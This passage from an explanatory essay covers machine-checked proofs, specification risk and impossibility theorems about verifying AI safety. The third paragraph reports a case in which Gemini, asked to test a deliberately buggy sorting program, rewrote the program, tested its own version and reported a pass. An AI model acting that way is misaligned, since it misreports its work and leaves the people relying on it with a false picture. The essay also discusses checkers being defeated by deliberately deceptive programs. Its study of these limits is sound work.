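In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the proof, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours. The saving in money was probably smaller. A reader of Cook's post put the computing cost at one or two million dollars,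 roughly the cost of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. That would make the AI about ten times cheaper.

Because the checker rejects invalid steps, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they still have to make sure that it proved the right statement. Kleppmann expects this to become the main challenge, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes it as the part of the job that humans still have to do.

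*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a failed attempt to have an early version of Google's Gemini write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version, and reported that it had passed. The paper also considers the controller of a nuclear reactor. A proof about the controller's code may need assumptions about how the reactor's temperature changes, and it can be extremely hard to ensure that those assumptions are reasonable.

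Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with the models and specifications they depend on. Easier proofs therefore make the most difference for software, where a proof can cover something very close to the code that will run. They help less directly with physical systems. Even if an AI proved the braking rule in seconds, someone would still have to measure how well the brakes work on a dusty floor. But easier proofs let engineers try out many specifications and see what follows from each, and Ammann expects AI to suggest improvements to models and find counterexamples that people have missed.

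### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent theorems appear to rule out any guarantee for general AI, but their scope depends on their definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

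In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof uses a program G that asks A about G itself:

1. G asks A whether G will eventually stop.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops.
3. A "yes" would therefore be false, so a safe system never gives that answer.
4. It follows that G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can prove this, but A can't say so.

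The theorem rules out a trusted system that never makes a false claim and solves every problem that people can provably solve. It does not rule out a very capable system that answers "don't know" about G. The definition of safety concerns false claims, not harm, and missing a single problem disqualifies a system as an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They prove a similar result for systems that state probabilities, even if the probabilities only have to be accurate to within 25 percentage points.

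Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether all the model's outputs would be acceptable. They define "acceptable" by a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If such a program existed, a model could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what the program predicted.

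However, developers don't have to verify every possible model. Melo and colleagues show that developers can build an unlimited number of acceptable systems from parts that already have proofs. Developers can also run the judge function on each output and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. This second method works for any model that always finishes its calculation, but someone still has to write a judge function that recognises harm.

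Some papers draw much stronger conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so the worst case probably takes an impractical amount of computation. It concludes that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible. That doesn't follow, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy for a system designed to be checked. The paper also argues that safe policies are a vanishingly small share of all possible policies, but developers don't choose policies at random. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the more limited claim that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. A verifier can still be useful if it gives up completeness, which means it sometimes rejects safe systems.

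*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how often the difficulty arises in practice. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, and whether one exists was still an open problem in November 2026. Watching the program run could prove that it is unsafe but never that it is safe.

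Ordinary programs were much easier to check. About 1.6% of 2.2 million short, randomly generated programs were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every known unsafe one. The programs that were hard to check were mostly written to defeat the checker. This is reassuring if the AI writing the programs has no reason to deceive anyone, but guarantees are supposed to cover an AI that does.

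Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work without judging every program correctly. It needs a checkable rule that admits every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The verifier for eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. The number of safe programs a gatekeeper rejects depends on its rule. In one experiment with tiny models of programs, a very simple rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 72% to 47% as the models grew from three states to five.
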